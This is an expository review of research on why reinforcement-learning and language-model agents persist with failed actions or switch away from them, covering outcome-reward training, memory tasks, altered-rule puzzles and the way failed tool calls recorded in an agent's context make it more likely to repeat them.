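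1. At first, every action is allowed with every feature.
2. In each state, the agent picks any action that at least one of the present features allows.
3. If an aversive signal follows, or the agent reaches a state where no action is allowed, it removes the action it has just taken from all the features that were present. The task then restarts.
4. The agent never restores a removed action.

There are finitely many pairs of features and actions, and the agent only removes them, so its behaviour rules eventually stop changing. Ameloot calls a set of pairs a strategy if it offers an action at the start, never produces an aversive signal and never leads to a state where it offers no action. His main theorem is that if a strategy exists for a starting state, A-learning never removes any part of it, and the agent avoids every aversive signal from that start once the rules have stopped changing.

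Such an agent might be useful when an action's reward alternates between good and bad. For example, one action might always give +1, while another gives +5 on each try for a long run, then −10 on each try for an equally long run, and so on. In Ameloot's simulation, each run lasted 800 tries, and a Q-learning algorithm updated its values with a constant step size. Its estimate for the second action rose and fell with the runs and never settled. If the −10 is used as an aversive signal, A-learning drops the second action the first time it receives −10 and keeps the safe one.

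The guarantee depends on what counts as an aversive signal. If a signal can follow an action even occasionally, the action is unsafe by definition, and giving it up is no mistake. But in the grid, every step fails one time in ten, and a failed step is harmless. If the agent treated these failures as aversive signals, it would have an 88% chance of giving up an open path within 20 tries. Every action would count as unsafe, so no safe strategy would exist and the theorem would offer no protection.

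The features can spread a false constraint to other situations. Suppose a robot hits a closed door while its only features are "door" and "daylight". It removes "forward" from the actions each feature allows. Later it won't go through an open door in daylight unless some other feature, such as "gap ahead", still allows it. The theorem also assumes the task stays the same. In the shortcut maze, an agent that had ruled out the new opening could never find it, and unlike Dyna-Q, it would not reconsider even if every other path closed.

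An agent is right to avoid an action permanently when the possible harm is large compared with the possible gain, a safe alternative exists and the danger doesn't go away. As a rough comparison, the agent whose key has failed once believes there is a 21% chance that the lock has been changed. If trying the key in a changed lock set off an alarm instead of just failing, another try would be worthwhile only if the alarm's harm were less than about 3.8 times the gain from opening the chest. If the alarm did more harm than that, the agent should stop after one failure, even though the lock is probably ordinary.

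An agent that only avoids signals may also avoid doing anything useful. In the navigation task that Ameloot analyses, running out of time is an aversive signal, so the agent can't stay safe by waiting. The agents in his design don't explore at random, because each random action would risk another signal.

### Replacing an outdated cue

An agent can hold on to a false constraint even when it receives contrary evidence without having to search for it. Whether it does so depends on whether its memory can discard old information. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with two sets of tasks.

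In the Endless T-Maze, the agent walks along a series of corridors. At the start of each one, it receives a cue to turn left or right at the far end. Every new cue makes the previous one worthless. The corridors either all have the same length or vary randomly up to a maximum. The researchers compared agents with different kinds of memory:

- An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that learn how much of the memory to keep and how much to overwrite at each step.
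- FFM, whose stored traces fade at a steady rate.
- SHM, which stores information in a matrix and learns which parts to strengthen or weaken.
- GTrXL, a transformer that keeps a record of its earlier internal states.

The table shows how often agents completed the maze with corridors of up to five steps, averaged over ten training runs.

| Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
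| 1, fixed length | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10, fixed length | 100% | 100% | 23% | 61% | 0% |
| 1, varying length | 100% | 92% | 55% | 47% | 26% |
| 3, varying length | 100% | 43% | 4% | 15% | 1% |
| 10, varying length | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the LSTM agents reliably replaced old cues when the corridors varied. A single corridor has no old cue to replace, so the results with one corridor show whether an agent can remember a cue at all. GTrXL mostly could not, so its failures in longer mazes are little evidence about its ability to replace cues. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that GTrXL trains poorly when rewards are rare.

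FFM gives clearer evidence. If its only problem were an 8% chance of error in each corridor, it would complete three corridors 78% of the time, but it completed them 43% of the time. With corridors of up to ten steps, its success rate fell from 100% in one corridor to 0% in three. It did well when the lengths were fixed, perhaps because the current cue was then always the same number of steps back, so the agent didn't have to work out which cue was outdated.

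The researchers attribute the LSTM's success to its gates. In mazes with fixed lengths, a recurrent network without gates succeeded in only a few of the conditions that differed from its training. A network with two gates did better, and the LSTM, which has three, performed best with new corridor lengths. This supports their explanation, although the networks also differ in other ways.

The other set of tasks, Color-Cubes, is closer to the problem of a changing environment. An agent has to find a cube of a given colour on a 5 × 5 grid while the other cubes occasionally jump to new places. It sees the colours only at certain moments, so it has to update what it remembers about one cube without losing the rest. In the harder version, it sees where the cubes are after a jump but not their colours, and has to infer which one moved. With several cubes, all the agents scored 0% in both versions.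 With one cube and nothing to update, the LSTM agents succeeded 52% of the time and the other agents with memory always did. The LSTM's advantage in the T-Maze may therefore not carry over to other tasks. Because no agent succeeded with several cubes, the results can't show which kind of memory is best at selective updating.

The T-Maze also gives the agent the new cue at the start of every corridor. The Dyna-Q agent in the shortcut maze had the opposite problem. It could have corrected its table after one real step through the opening, but it never took that step. To drop a false constraint, an agent must be able to find evidence against it and update on that evidence, and the two experiments test these abilities separately.

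### Collapse into inaction

The most extreme false constraint is a belief that nothing will work. Psychologists call something similar learned helplessness. Animals given shocks they couldn't control may later fail to escape shocks they could avoid. The effect depends on whether the animal had control, not on how unpleasant the shocks were. In *The Agency Circuit*, Shahid (2026) argues that reinforcement-learning agents can similarly stop acting after repeated penalties.

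Shahid's agents had to cross a 20 × 20 grid with a 5 × 5 trap zone in the middle. Every action inside the zone brought a penalty, and reaching the goal earned a reward of 10. A standard DQN agent and one with an added curiosity reward almost never reached the goal. Once in the zone, they stayed there for nearly all of the 500-step episode. According to Shahid, the penalties made all actions look futile, and curiosity didn't help because the trap was entirely predictable.

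The proposed remedy adds a network that estimates "helplessness" from the last 50 steps by predicting how much penalty will follow. The system makes one random move if the estimate is above 0.8, the agent is in the trap zone, and there has been no recent intervention. Agents with this addition reached the goal in most episodes. They also coped with two new traps, one where moves failed 90% of the time and one that sent them back to the start.

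The comparison with learned helplessness is weak. The agents could only move up, down, left or right, so they could not choose to do nothing, and the DQN agent's sample path shows a repetitive loop, which looks more like persistence than giving up. More importantly, every agent could control what happened to it, since it could always walk out of the original trap. No group received the same penalties without being able to stop them, so the experiment can't show whether lack of control made a difference.

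It isn't clear that penalties caused the failure either. Unless a wall is in the way, the edge of the zone is at most three moves from any cell inside it, and every extra move inside brings another penalty, so leaving would be better even for an agent that never reaches the goal. Shahid reports no runs without the trap zone, which would have shown whether the DQN agent could find the goal at all. The size of the penalty is also uncertain, because the text gives 0.1 and the grid diagram gives 2.0.

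The remedy's rule includes the location of the trap zone, which the other agents never received, so it had an unfair advantage. Its success is also hard to explain from the published settings. Each intervention raises a "control" value towards 1. This value suppresses the helplessness estimate and then shrinks by 0.5% per step. If it reaches 1, the estimate can't pass the threshold again for about 320 steps, so the system can make at most two random moves per episode. The standard agent already makes about 50, since it acts randomly one time in ten at the end of its exploration schedule. The control value only determines when the next intervention may happen and doesn't affect the agent's other choices.

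A proper test would give two groups of agents identical penalties but let only one group stop them by its own actions. Both groups would then face a trap they could escape, with waiting as one of the available actions. Until someone runs this test, Huang and Ontañón's agents with the heaviest penalty, which avoided invalid units but never scored, are arguably a better example of collapse.

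## How training makes an agent persist or switch

A false constraint can last because the agent never tries the action that would disprove it. A similar gap in experience can stop training from teaching an agent to switch. Outcome-reward reinforcement learning rewards a whole attempt only if it succeeds. This could make an agent more stubborn, because the familiar action usually works and so appears in most of the rewarded attempts. It could just as plausibly make the agent more responsive, because an agent that gives up on the key in time also wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested these predictions in their key-and-chest game and observed both effects, depending on how often the agent already switched and won before this training began.

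### From hedging to decisions

The researchers started with the small language models that had learned to hedge by imitating a script. Each had trained from scratch on 9 million of the script's games. The standard model had 10.7 million weights. The games contained nine test rules and 30 other rules. Each test rule paired an obstacle with a familiar tool.

Each failure shifted the models' choices more for rules they had seen in 90,000 games than for rules they had seen in 900, so seeing a rule more often in these games did not make the models more resistant to evidence.

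The models then went through reinforcement learning, usually over 102,400 attempts, and received a reward of 1 whenever they left the room within a move limit. The table shows how often they chose the hammer before and after this training.

| Rules that change | Failures so far | Correct belief | Hammer, before | Hammer, after | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
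| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

In each case, the models moved towards the better tool, whether or not it was the familiar one, because this wins more games. Suppose one lock in twenty has changed, the key has failed twice and one try is left. The hammer then works 57% of the time and the key 35%. A model that chooses the hammer 56% of the time wins 47% of these games. Choosing it 77% of the time raises the win rate to 52%, and always choosing it raises the rate to 57%. After a single failure the key is better, so reducing the hammer's share from 22% to 10% raises the win rate from 54% to 59%.

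Training therefore made the models more decisive but less calibrated. A 10% probability of switching no longer means that the model estimates a 10% chance that the lock has changed. On new problems, the models gained 74% to 95% of the extra reward that the best possible policy would have earned.

### Why a group without a success teaches nothing

The training method was GRPO, which gives a model several attempts at the same problem and compares their rewards. In the version used here, the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If four attempts earn 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.25, so each failure has an advantage of −0.25 and the success has an advantage of +0.75. The update makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If only the successful attempt used the hammer, the model becomes more likely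 to use it in that situation.

If all four attempts fail, the average is 0 and so is every advantage, so the weights don't change. They also don't change if all four succeed. At an ordinary lock, most groups of four attempts contain only wins and so have no effect, which weakens the argument that frequent wins with the key must make an agent stubborn.

However, this property hurts the agent when the lock has changed. If every attempt in the group keeps using the key, every attempt fails and none of the failures changes the policy. The model can fail thousands of times without becoming any less likely to use the key, whereas a penalty for each failure would make even a confident policy slightly less likely to use it each time.

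### When the right switch is rare

To find out what happens when a model hardly ever switches, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues had a second script play some of the training games. This script kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter in the later reinforcement learning. By varying how many games each script played, they varied how often the switch after two failures appeared, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. Switching after two failures was still the better choice.

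When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 attempts learned to switch. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning even reduced the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half. Groups with a changed lock rarely contained a success, while the key kept earning rewards on ordinary locks.

The model also usually learned either all nine rules or none. The researchers counted a rule as learned if the model's switch probability after two or three failures rose by more than five percentage points, beyond measurement noise. Across 210 runs, the model learned none of the rules in 138, all nine in 53 and some in only 19. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its switch probability there rose by 93 points.

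The researchers suggest that all the rules share one mechanism inside the network, so success with any obstacle strengthens switching everywhere. They did not examine the networks to check this.

### Counting successful groups

A run "takes off" if it learns more than half of the nine rules. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could estimate its chance of doing so before training, from the number of groups likely to contain a winning switch. Let q be the probability that one attempt at a problem switches after two or three failures and then wins, N the number of attempts in a group and r the number of times the problem appears. The expected number of successful groups is

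D = Σ r(1 − (1 − q)^N)

where the sum runs over all the problems in the run. On an ordinary lock q is zero, because the hammer does nothing. The researchers then fitted a curve to 400 runs:

P(take-off) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D))

About 35 expected successful groups give even odds, 10 give a chance of about one in ten, and 80 give about nine in ten.

As a hypothetical calculation, suppose a run has 102,400 attempts and no problem repeats. 5% of the problems have a changed lock, and each attempt at one of those has a 1% chance of a winning switch.

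| Attempts per group | Groups | Groups with a changed lock | Chance that such a group succeeds | Expected successful groups | Chance of take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 3.9% | 50 | 69% |
| 64 | 1,600 | 80 | 47% | 38 | 53% |
| 256 | 400 | 20 | 92% | 18 | 23% |

The expected number of winning attempts is the same in all three runs, about 51. With larger groups, more of these wins fall into the same group. In the experiments, too, fewer runs took off when groups were larger. With the most frequent switch and 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

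The researchers explain this by saying that a second winner adds little, because the group already pushes the policy towards the hammer. That can't be the whole explanation, because under the advantage formula two winners in a group of 256 together push the policy almost twice as hard as one. The optimizer, which rescales each update, may account for some of the difference, but the count of groups was also the best predictor with a simpler optimizer without this adaptive rescaling.

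More attempts can make up for a rare switch. With the switch in 1 of 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs given four or eight times as many attempts took off, and the curve predicts 15.1. This match is weaker evidence for the curve than a match on new runs would be, because these runs were probably among the 400 used to fit it. If the switch were ten times rarer still, the formula implies that a run would need about 40 times the original number of attempts for a 50% chance of taking off.

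Repeating problems helped too. With groups of 256, all 10 runs took off when they went through the same 400 problems eight times, compared with 1 of 10 when they went through them once. The longer runs also had eight times as many attempts, but repetition helped even when the number of groups stayed the same. With groups of 4, 6 of 10 runs took off when each problem appeared once, and all 10 did when each appeared 32 times. The count predicts about 6 in both cases because it uses the model's chance of success before reinforcement learning and does not include how that chance grows with practice. After 100 updates, the chance of a winning switch had grown sixfold on problems the model had seen eight times. It had also grown about 2.5-fold on separate test problems, so the model had not merely memorised its training problems.

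Restarting from the original model, by contrast, lost the progress already made. When the researchers spent a fixed budget on a single run, it took off for 9 of ten models. When they split the same budget into separate runs, at least one took off for 7 models with two runs, 5 with four and 3 with eight. Continuing a run that had not taken off worked in 21 of 30 cases. If these results carry over to larger models, an engineer whose agent has not yet learned to switch should probably keep training it.

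### How far the count applies

The figure of 35 successful groups comes from one game and one training method. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied the method in twelve ways over 840 further runs. Lower learning rates and the simpler optimizer required two to three times as many successful groups, and a strong penalty for moving away from the original model required about one and a half times as many. Model size made no detectable difference in the range from 1.3 million to 85 million weights. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of attempts or distinct problems, but the researchers could not predict the threshold for settings outside the range they had fitted.

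These results come from one synthetic world, with models far smaller than the language models people use as agents. The researchers tested only GRPO and only one type of conflict, in which an agent has to switch after its own failures. They could estimate q closely even when a winning switch was very rare, because they computed its probability at each decision and sampled only the rest of the attempt. With a large model that has many possible actions, researchers might have to estimate q by sampling alone, which is hard when the right switch hardly ever occurs.

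The researchers ran only preliminary tests on OLMo-3-7B, a model trained on ordinary text that has about 80 times as many weights as their largest model. After one failure, the final version switched more often than the version before post-training. But post-training also taught the model to imitate examples and learn from preferences, so the change can't be attributed to outcome rewards. The final model won only 60% of games with ordinary locks, mostly because it replied with invalid actions, so the researchers could not run reinforcement learning on it or test the count.

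### Familiar rules against stated ones

Other studies show that pretrained models can stick to familiar behaviour even when told what has changed. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested language models on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which text blocks on the board set the rules. For example, "wall is stop" prevents the player from walking through walls until the player pushes those words apart. Other levels contain rules such as "lava is safe". The prompt listed the rules in force, so the constraints were not hidden. The table shows how often models completed a level when they chose their moves directly.

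| Player | Familiar rules | Altered rules | Rules that change during the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 16% | 7% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 13% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 62% | 13% | 10% |
| People who had watched a tutorial | 96% | 82% | 78% |

The two stronger models lost most of their success when the rules changed. People also succeeded less often, so the altered levels may be somewhat harder for other reasons. Llama rarely succeeded even with familiar rules, which leaves little room to measure the effect of altered ones. Models can also fail at this game for reasons other than falling back on familiar rules. *Baba is LLM* (2025) describes models that treated a rule "Baba is move" as necessary for movement, or took the rule "flag is win" to mean that the level contained a flag.

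Xu and colleagues ran a more direct test that avoids some of these problems. They selected 45 situations in which the altered and familiar rules called for different moves, and subtracted the probability of the familiar rule's move from that of the altered rule's move. A negative score means the model gave the familiar move a higher probability. When the rules were written in ordinary language, scores fell as models grew, from −0.10 to −0.18 between the smallest and largest Llama models and from 0.48 to 0.09 between the smallest and largest Qwen models. When the rules were written as code, scores rose with model size, reaching 0.29 for the largest Llama model. So the larger models could use an altered rule, but less reliably when it was written in ordinary language.

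In this study, as in the small-model experiments, a strong habit could outweigh contrary evidence. The study did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether that training strengthened the habit. It also can't distinguish warranted from unwarranted persistence, because the stated rule leaves no doubt that the familiar move is wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested a remedy consistent with the idea that a model needs training examples in which the familiar rule fails. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 600 pairs of examples. The two examples in each pair had the same map but contradictory rules, and the model had to write code for how the game would behave. A search program then used this code to find the moves. The method solved 76% of levels with altered rules, compared with 60% after ordinary training on examples. With familiar rules, the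 gap was smaller, at 93% compared with 89%.

### Do reasoning models override instructions?

More direct evidence for the stubbornness prediction comes from models trained to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known puzzles and competition problems so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one puzzle, the rabbits from the Fibonacci problem are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and produced the usual growing sequence.

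The table shows results on 80 altered puzzles. The last two columns include only attempts that another language model classified as taking the altered condition into account early on.

| Model | All attempts, ordinary | All attempts, reasoning | Condition noticed, ordinary | Condition noticed, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 74% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 80% | 66% |
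| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 70% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54% | 51% | 66% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30% | 38% | 41% | 39% |

Each of the first three rows compares one model with its reasoning mode off and on, so the large drops for Qwen3 and Claude reflect longer reasoning rather than different training. *When Thinking Fails*, a study of more than 20 models, similarly found that step-by-step reasoning made them worse at following stated constraints. Only the last two rows compare models with different training. QwQ solved more puzzles overall than its ordinary counterpart because it noticed the altered condition more often.

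The comparison closest to the chest game involves Open-Reasoner-Zero, a method that rewards a model only for a correct final answer. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on 34 altered problems from a mathematics competition fell from 51% to 43%, while a 32-billion-parameter model's rose from 46% to 49%. The margins of error are larger than either difference.

Some of the answer keys are also wrong. In one published sample, the task is to find when (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) equals 2, and the key lists x = 3 and x = −1, although the fraction is undefined at −1. A model that correctly answers 3 gets no credit. Such errors could make careful reasoning look like stubbornness, at least on the math problems.

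Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that findings like these fit their account, in which training strengthens whatever behavior succeeds. If altered problems were rare in a reasoning model's training, ignoring odd conditions and giving the standard solution would nearly always have earned the reward. This is plausible, but nobody has counted such problems in the training of these models, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which part of reinforcement learning might be responsible.

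Breaking the habit can also hurt performance. When Jang and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short, its success rate rose from 30% to 51% on the altered competition problems but fell from 73% to 29% on the original versions.

### Greedy choice

An agent can also persist because it settles too early on the best action it has found. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Gemma2, a family of open language models, on a choice between ten buttons with different average rewards. Each model had 50 tries and received a noisy reward after each one. The smallest model tried only 40% of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten tries and kept pressing the best one they had found.

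Not knowing a better strategy doesn't fully explain this. The researchers asked the largest model to use a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of less-tried options. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time.

Reinforcement learning eventually made the smallest model less greedy. The share of buttons it tried had fallen after 10,000 updates, but after 30,000 it was about 12 percentage points above its starting value. The model still explored too little. After training with an extra reward for each new button it tried, it tried 70% of the buttons instead of 50%. With this bonus, training could make a new action more likely even if that action earned no other reward.

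Like the chest game, this result shows that rewarding success doesn't necessarily make an agent stubborn. The conditions were favourable, though, because the model already tried several buttons without special training and every press returned a reward it could compare with the others. Schmied and colleagues did not make the best button rare in the model's earlier behaviour, the way the late-switching script made the hammer rare, so their results can't test the count of successful groups. No button stopped working partway through either, so a model that kept pressing a good one never had to tell whether a failure was bad luck or a lasting change.

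## How the record of a failed action leads to its repetition

Rewards in training are one source of persistence. Another is the record that a language-model agent reads of its own failures, which can make it repeat an action within a single episode. After each action, the harness adds the action to the context exactly as the model wrote it, followed by the result. If Cₜ is the context before step t, aₜ the action and oₜ the result, the next context is

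Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

where ⊕ adds text at the end. After a failure, the result is usually an error message. Designers expect this record to prevent a repetition because it gives the model evidence it didn't have before. But language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and text often repeats itself. Once a call is in the context, the model can copy it, whether the call worked or not.

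### Corrective gain

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Esmail Gumaan measured which of these two influences is stronger. The measure is the corrective gain, the amount by which the record of a failed call a and its error message o lowers the log-probability of writing the same call again:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

Here π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes the call when its context is C. The logarithms are natural, so a difference of 1, called a nat, corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The gain is positive when the record makes a repetition less likely, as designers intend, and negative when it makes one more likely.

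To separate the effect of the call's wording from the effect of being told that it failed, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, o₀, which acknowledges the call without revealing whether it worked:

wording effect = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o₀)) − log π(a | C)

failure effect = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o)) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o₀))

The two effects add up to −G. In one test item, the correct call is find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann'), and the failed call asks for find_contacts, a tool that doesn't exist. Suppose the model gives the failed call these log-probabilities:

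| Context | Log-probability of the failed call |
|---|---|
| Before the attempt | −30.00 |
| After the call and a neutral reply | −8.31 |
| After the call and its error message | −6.08 |

The wording effect is 21.69 nats, the failure effect is 2.23 and the gain is −23.92. The starting value is invented, but the changes are averages for SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model in the study. The error message should have lowered the log-probability but raised it slightly, perhaps because the message mentions the tool and its argument again.

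The study tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights in a simulated office with twelve tools. Every model received the same failed calls, made from correct ones by fixed edits such as misspelling a tool's name or leaving out an argument. The gain averaged −17.38 nats and was negative on at least 90% of items for every model. The wording accounted for 83% of the effect.

Among four candidates (the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Gumaan also tested the models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). They never produced the failed call before the attempt, but afterwards they reproduced it exactly on 19% of items on average. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the call on 27% to 43% of items, one other model did so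 on 3%, and the remaining two never did.

Copying raised the probability of the failed call more than that of the correct one. The correct call became 4.30 nats more likely, and the failed call gained 13.12 nats more than that. In a control test with two of the models, the record showed a different wrong call failing instead. The original wrong call was then 13.71 nats less likely than when the record contained it, so much of the effect depends on the exact wording.

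Three of the models also repaired short Python programs, using Python's own error messages. The gain was again negative, about one nat per token in both settings. For one model, the error message lowered the log-probability of the failed program by 0.67 nats, as intended, but the wording raised it by 71.02 nats. So a model can respond to an error message and still become far more likely to repeat the error.

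Neither shortening the error message nor lengthening it to name the correct argument made a measurable difference. This fits Xu and Wu's finding that the error text hardly matters when the mistake is in the agent's own call. After the same call failed a second time, the model was 3.33 nats more likely to repeat it than after a single failure, whereas under the belief calculation it should have been less likely to.

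### Four remedies

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions in the office on 24 tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task.

| What the harness does after a failure | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier one | Episodes that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and its error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
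| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keeps the record but bans the failed call | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

The harness can replace the failed call with a description of the failure, such as "attempt 1 failed", with the tool's name and the type of error. In the fixed test items, this removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that the attempt had failed worked at least as well in the two models that received it, so the benefit comes from leaving out the call rather than from the explanation. The evidence was weaker when the model chose its own actions, because the fall from 31% to 16% across 24 tasks could be chance. The model can also arrive at the same wrong call again from the goal and the list of tools, without copying anything. On one task, it wrote the same invalid call five times in a row with both the standard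 record and the description.

A ban can be built into the decoder, the software that turns the model's probabilities into text. The decoder then blocks the last token of a failed call whenever the tokens before it match that call. Blocking the first token would also rule out a corrected call that starts the same way. Repeats fell to 8%, a drop too large to be chance, but the model did not solve more tasks. On the task where it had made five identical calls, it now kept the invalid call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, which the study does not count as a repeat. A ban would also block useful retries after temporary errors, so a harness would have to make an exception for them. This experiment could not reveal that drawback because the calls in the office failed for lasting reasons.

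Telling the models not to repeat a failed call raised the call's log-probability by 0.07 nats, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The instruction may simply be too general to outweigh an exact text that the model can copy. Gumaan points to evidence that forbidding something by name can make a model more likely to mention it, but that explanation fits poorly here because the instruction did not name the failed call. The model did solve 14 tasks with the instruction, up from 10 without it, for reasons the study leaves open.

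Deleting the failed attempt multiplied exact repeats by 2.6. Deletion restores the context that led to the failure, and under greedy decoding the same context always leads to the same action. The resulting repeat rate of 80% is close to the maximum, because the first of five identical failures doesn't count as a repeat. The agent is then like an agent without memory that pushes against a wall. Random sampling would let it try something else, but it would still have no record of the failure. In the chest game, an agent that starts afresh after each failure keeps its initial belief of 5% that the lock has changed.

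None of the remedies that clearly reduced repetition increased the number of tasks solved, partly because the model had other problems. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting, when it should have called a tool.

### Retries in a contaminated context

Fresh starts have a better reputation elsewhere. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that an agent should always clear its context before it retries a task, because the failed attempt contaminates the next one. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every later attempt in the same context with a lower probability, p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is then

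P = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

Yang applied this to figures that the company Verdent published for its coding agent. The agent solved 76.1% of a set of software problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. Three independent attempts with the same chance of success would have solved 98.6%. The formula gives 81.2% if p₁ is 11.3%. If each attempt takes eight steps, the error rate per step rises from 3.4% to 23.9% after a failure, a factor of 7.1.

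The close fit is weak evidence, because a formula with two adjustable probabilities can match almost any two figures. Differences in difficulty between problems explain these two equally well. If the agent always solved 73% of the problems and had an 11.3% chance of solving each of the others at every attempt, it would solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, without any contamination. Yang's comparison supports this explanation. Two other coding agents started afresh for each of five attempts, so earlier attempts could not contaminate their contexts, but they still fell 35 and 37 percentage points short of what independent attempts would achieve, compared with only 17 for Verdent's agent.

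The advice to clear the context also follows from two assumptions, that p₁ is lower than p₀ and that a fresh attempt has the same chance of succeeding as the first. The second is false for the greedy agent in the simulated office, because its fresh attempt is certain to fail in the same way.

### A puzzle that false reports made easier

If a model makes poor use of accurate feedback, making the feedback worse may not hurt its performance. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) found an extreme case of this using a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Whether a part can move depends on the positions of the others, and the agent has to discover these dependencies by trial and error. It succeeds if it moves one particular part within 20 steps.

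In a simulated version, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials when it received correct reports. The researchers then made the simulation report the opposite of what an action had done, with a fixed probability. Success peaked at about 66% of trials when 40% of the reports were false, and fell when more were false. A single yes-or-no report that is wrong 40% of the time carries only about 3% as much information as a reliable one, so the model did best when the reports were almost worthless. This suggests that it had made very poor use of the correct ones.

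Zenkri and Brock suspect that the false reports broke up loops, which they defined as any series of three or more actions that appeared at least twice in a trial. About 80% of trials with correct reports contained a loop, and loops were about 26% less common when 40% of reports were false. When a part doesn't move, the next observation is the same as the last, so the model is likely to choose the same action again unless a false report changes the context. Likewise, in the fresh starts, an unchanged context led to the same action.

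This explanation rests on a correlation between loops and failure, which could arise partly because trials that succeed early leave less time for loops. Each level of noise also had only 30 trials. An experiment with a real robot and another OpenAI model, o1, gave similar but weaker evidence. The model solved the puzzle in 80% of trials whether it received camera images or exact descriptions, but took up to 11 steps with images and 15 with descriptions. The false reports help diagnose the problem but are not a remedy. A simple strategy modelled on how people solve such puzzles always succeeded with exact descriptions.

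### What happens in larger models

In *Feedback That Backfires*, the effect weakened as models grew, but the evidence comes from one model family. Across the three SmolLM2 models, the gain went from −23.92 to −18.62 to −13.91 nats. The wording effect fell by almost half while the failure effect stayed at a little over 2 nats, so the larger models copied less but didn't make better use of the error message. Differences between families can outweigh size, since Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights had the same gain as SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion.

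A line through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion weights. Leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan reports the figure mainly to warn against relying on it. Larger models also don't always copy less. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied two families of models with up to 13 billion weights. The largest were four times as resistant as the smallest to false claims in their context, but twice as likely to copy arbitrary tokens from it. A failed call with an error message contains both a claim the model should reject and text it can copy, so these results don't predict how a large model will respond to one.

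Some large models make more mistakes after reading their own earlier ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion weights. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, and their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the history also helped the other models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that a similar effect within single answers grows with model size.

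In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted a random wrong answer in earlier turns of a multiple-choice task to test whether models would repeat it. When the planted answer appeared ten times, seven open models with 2 to 9 billion weights chose it in 75% to 99% of the cases they got wrong. If their errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, the figure would have been 33%. On problems about shapes, planted mistakes lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. Training with planted mistakes made small models much better at ignoring them, but not reliably better at correcting their own answers over several attempts.

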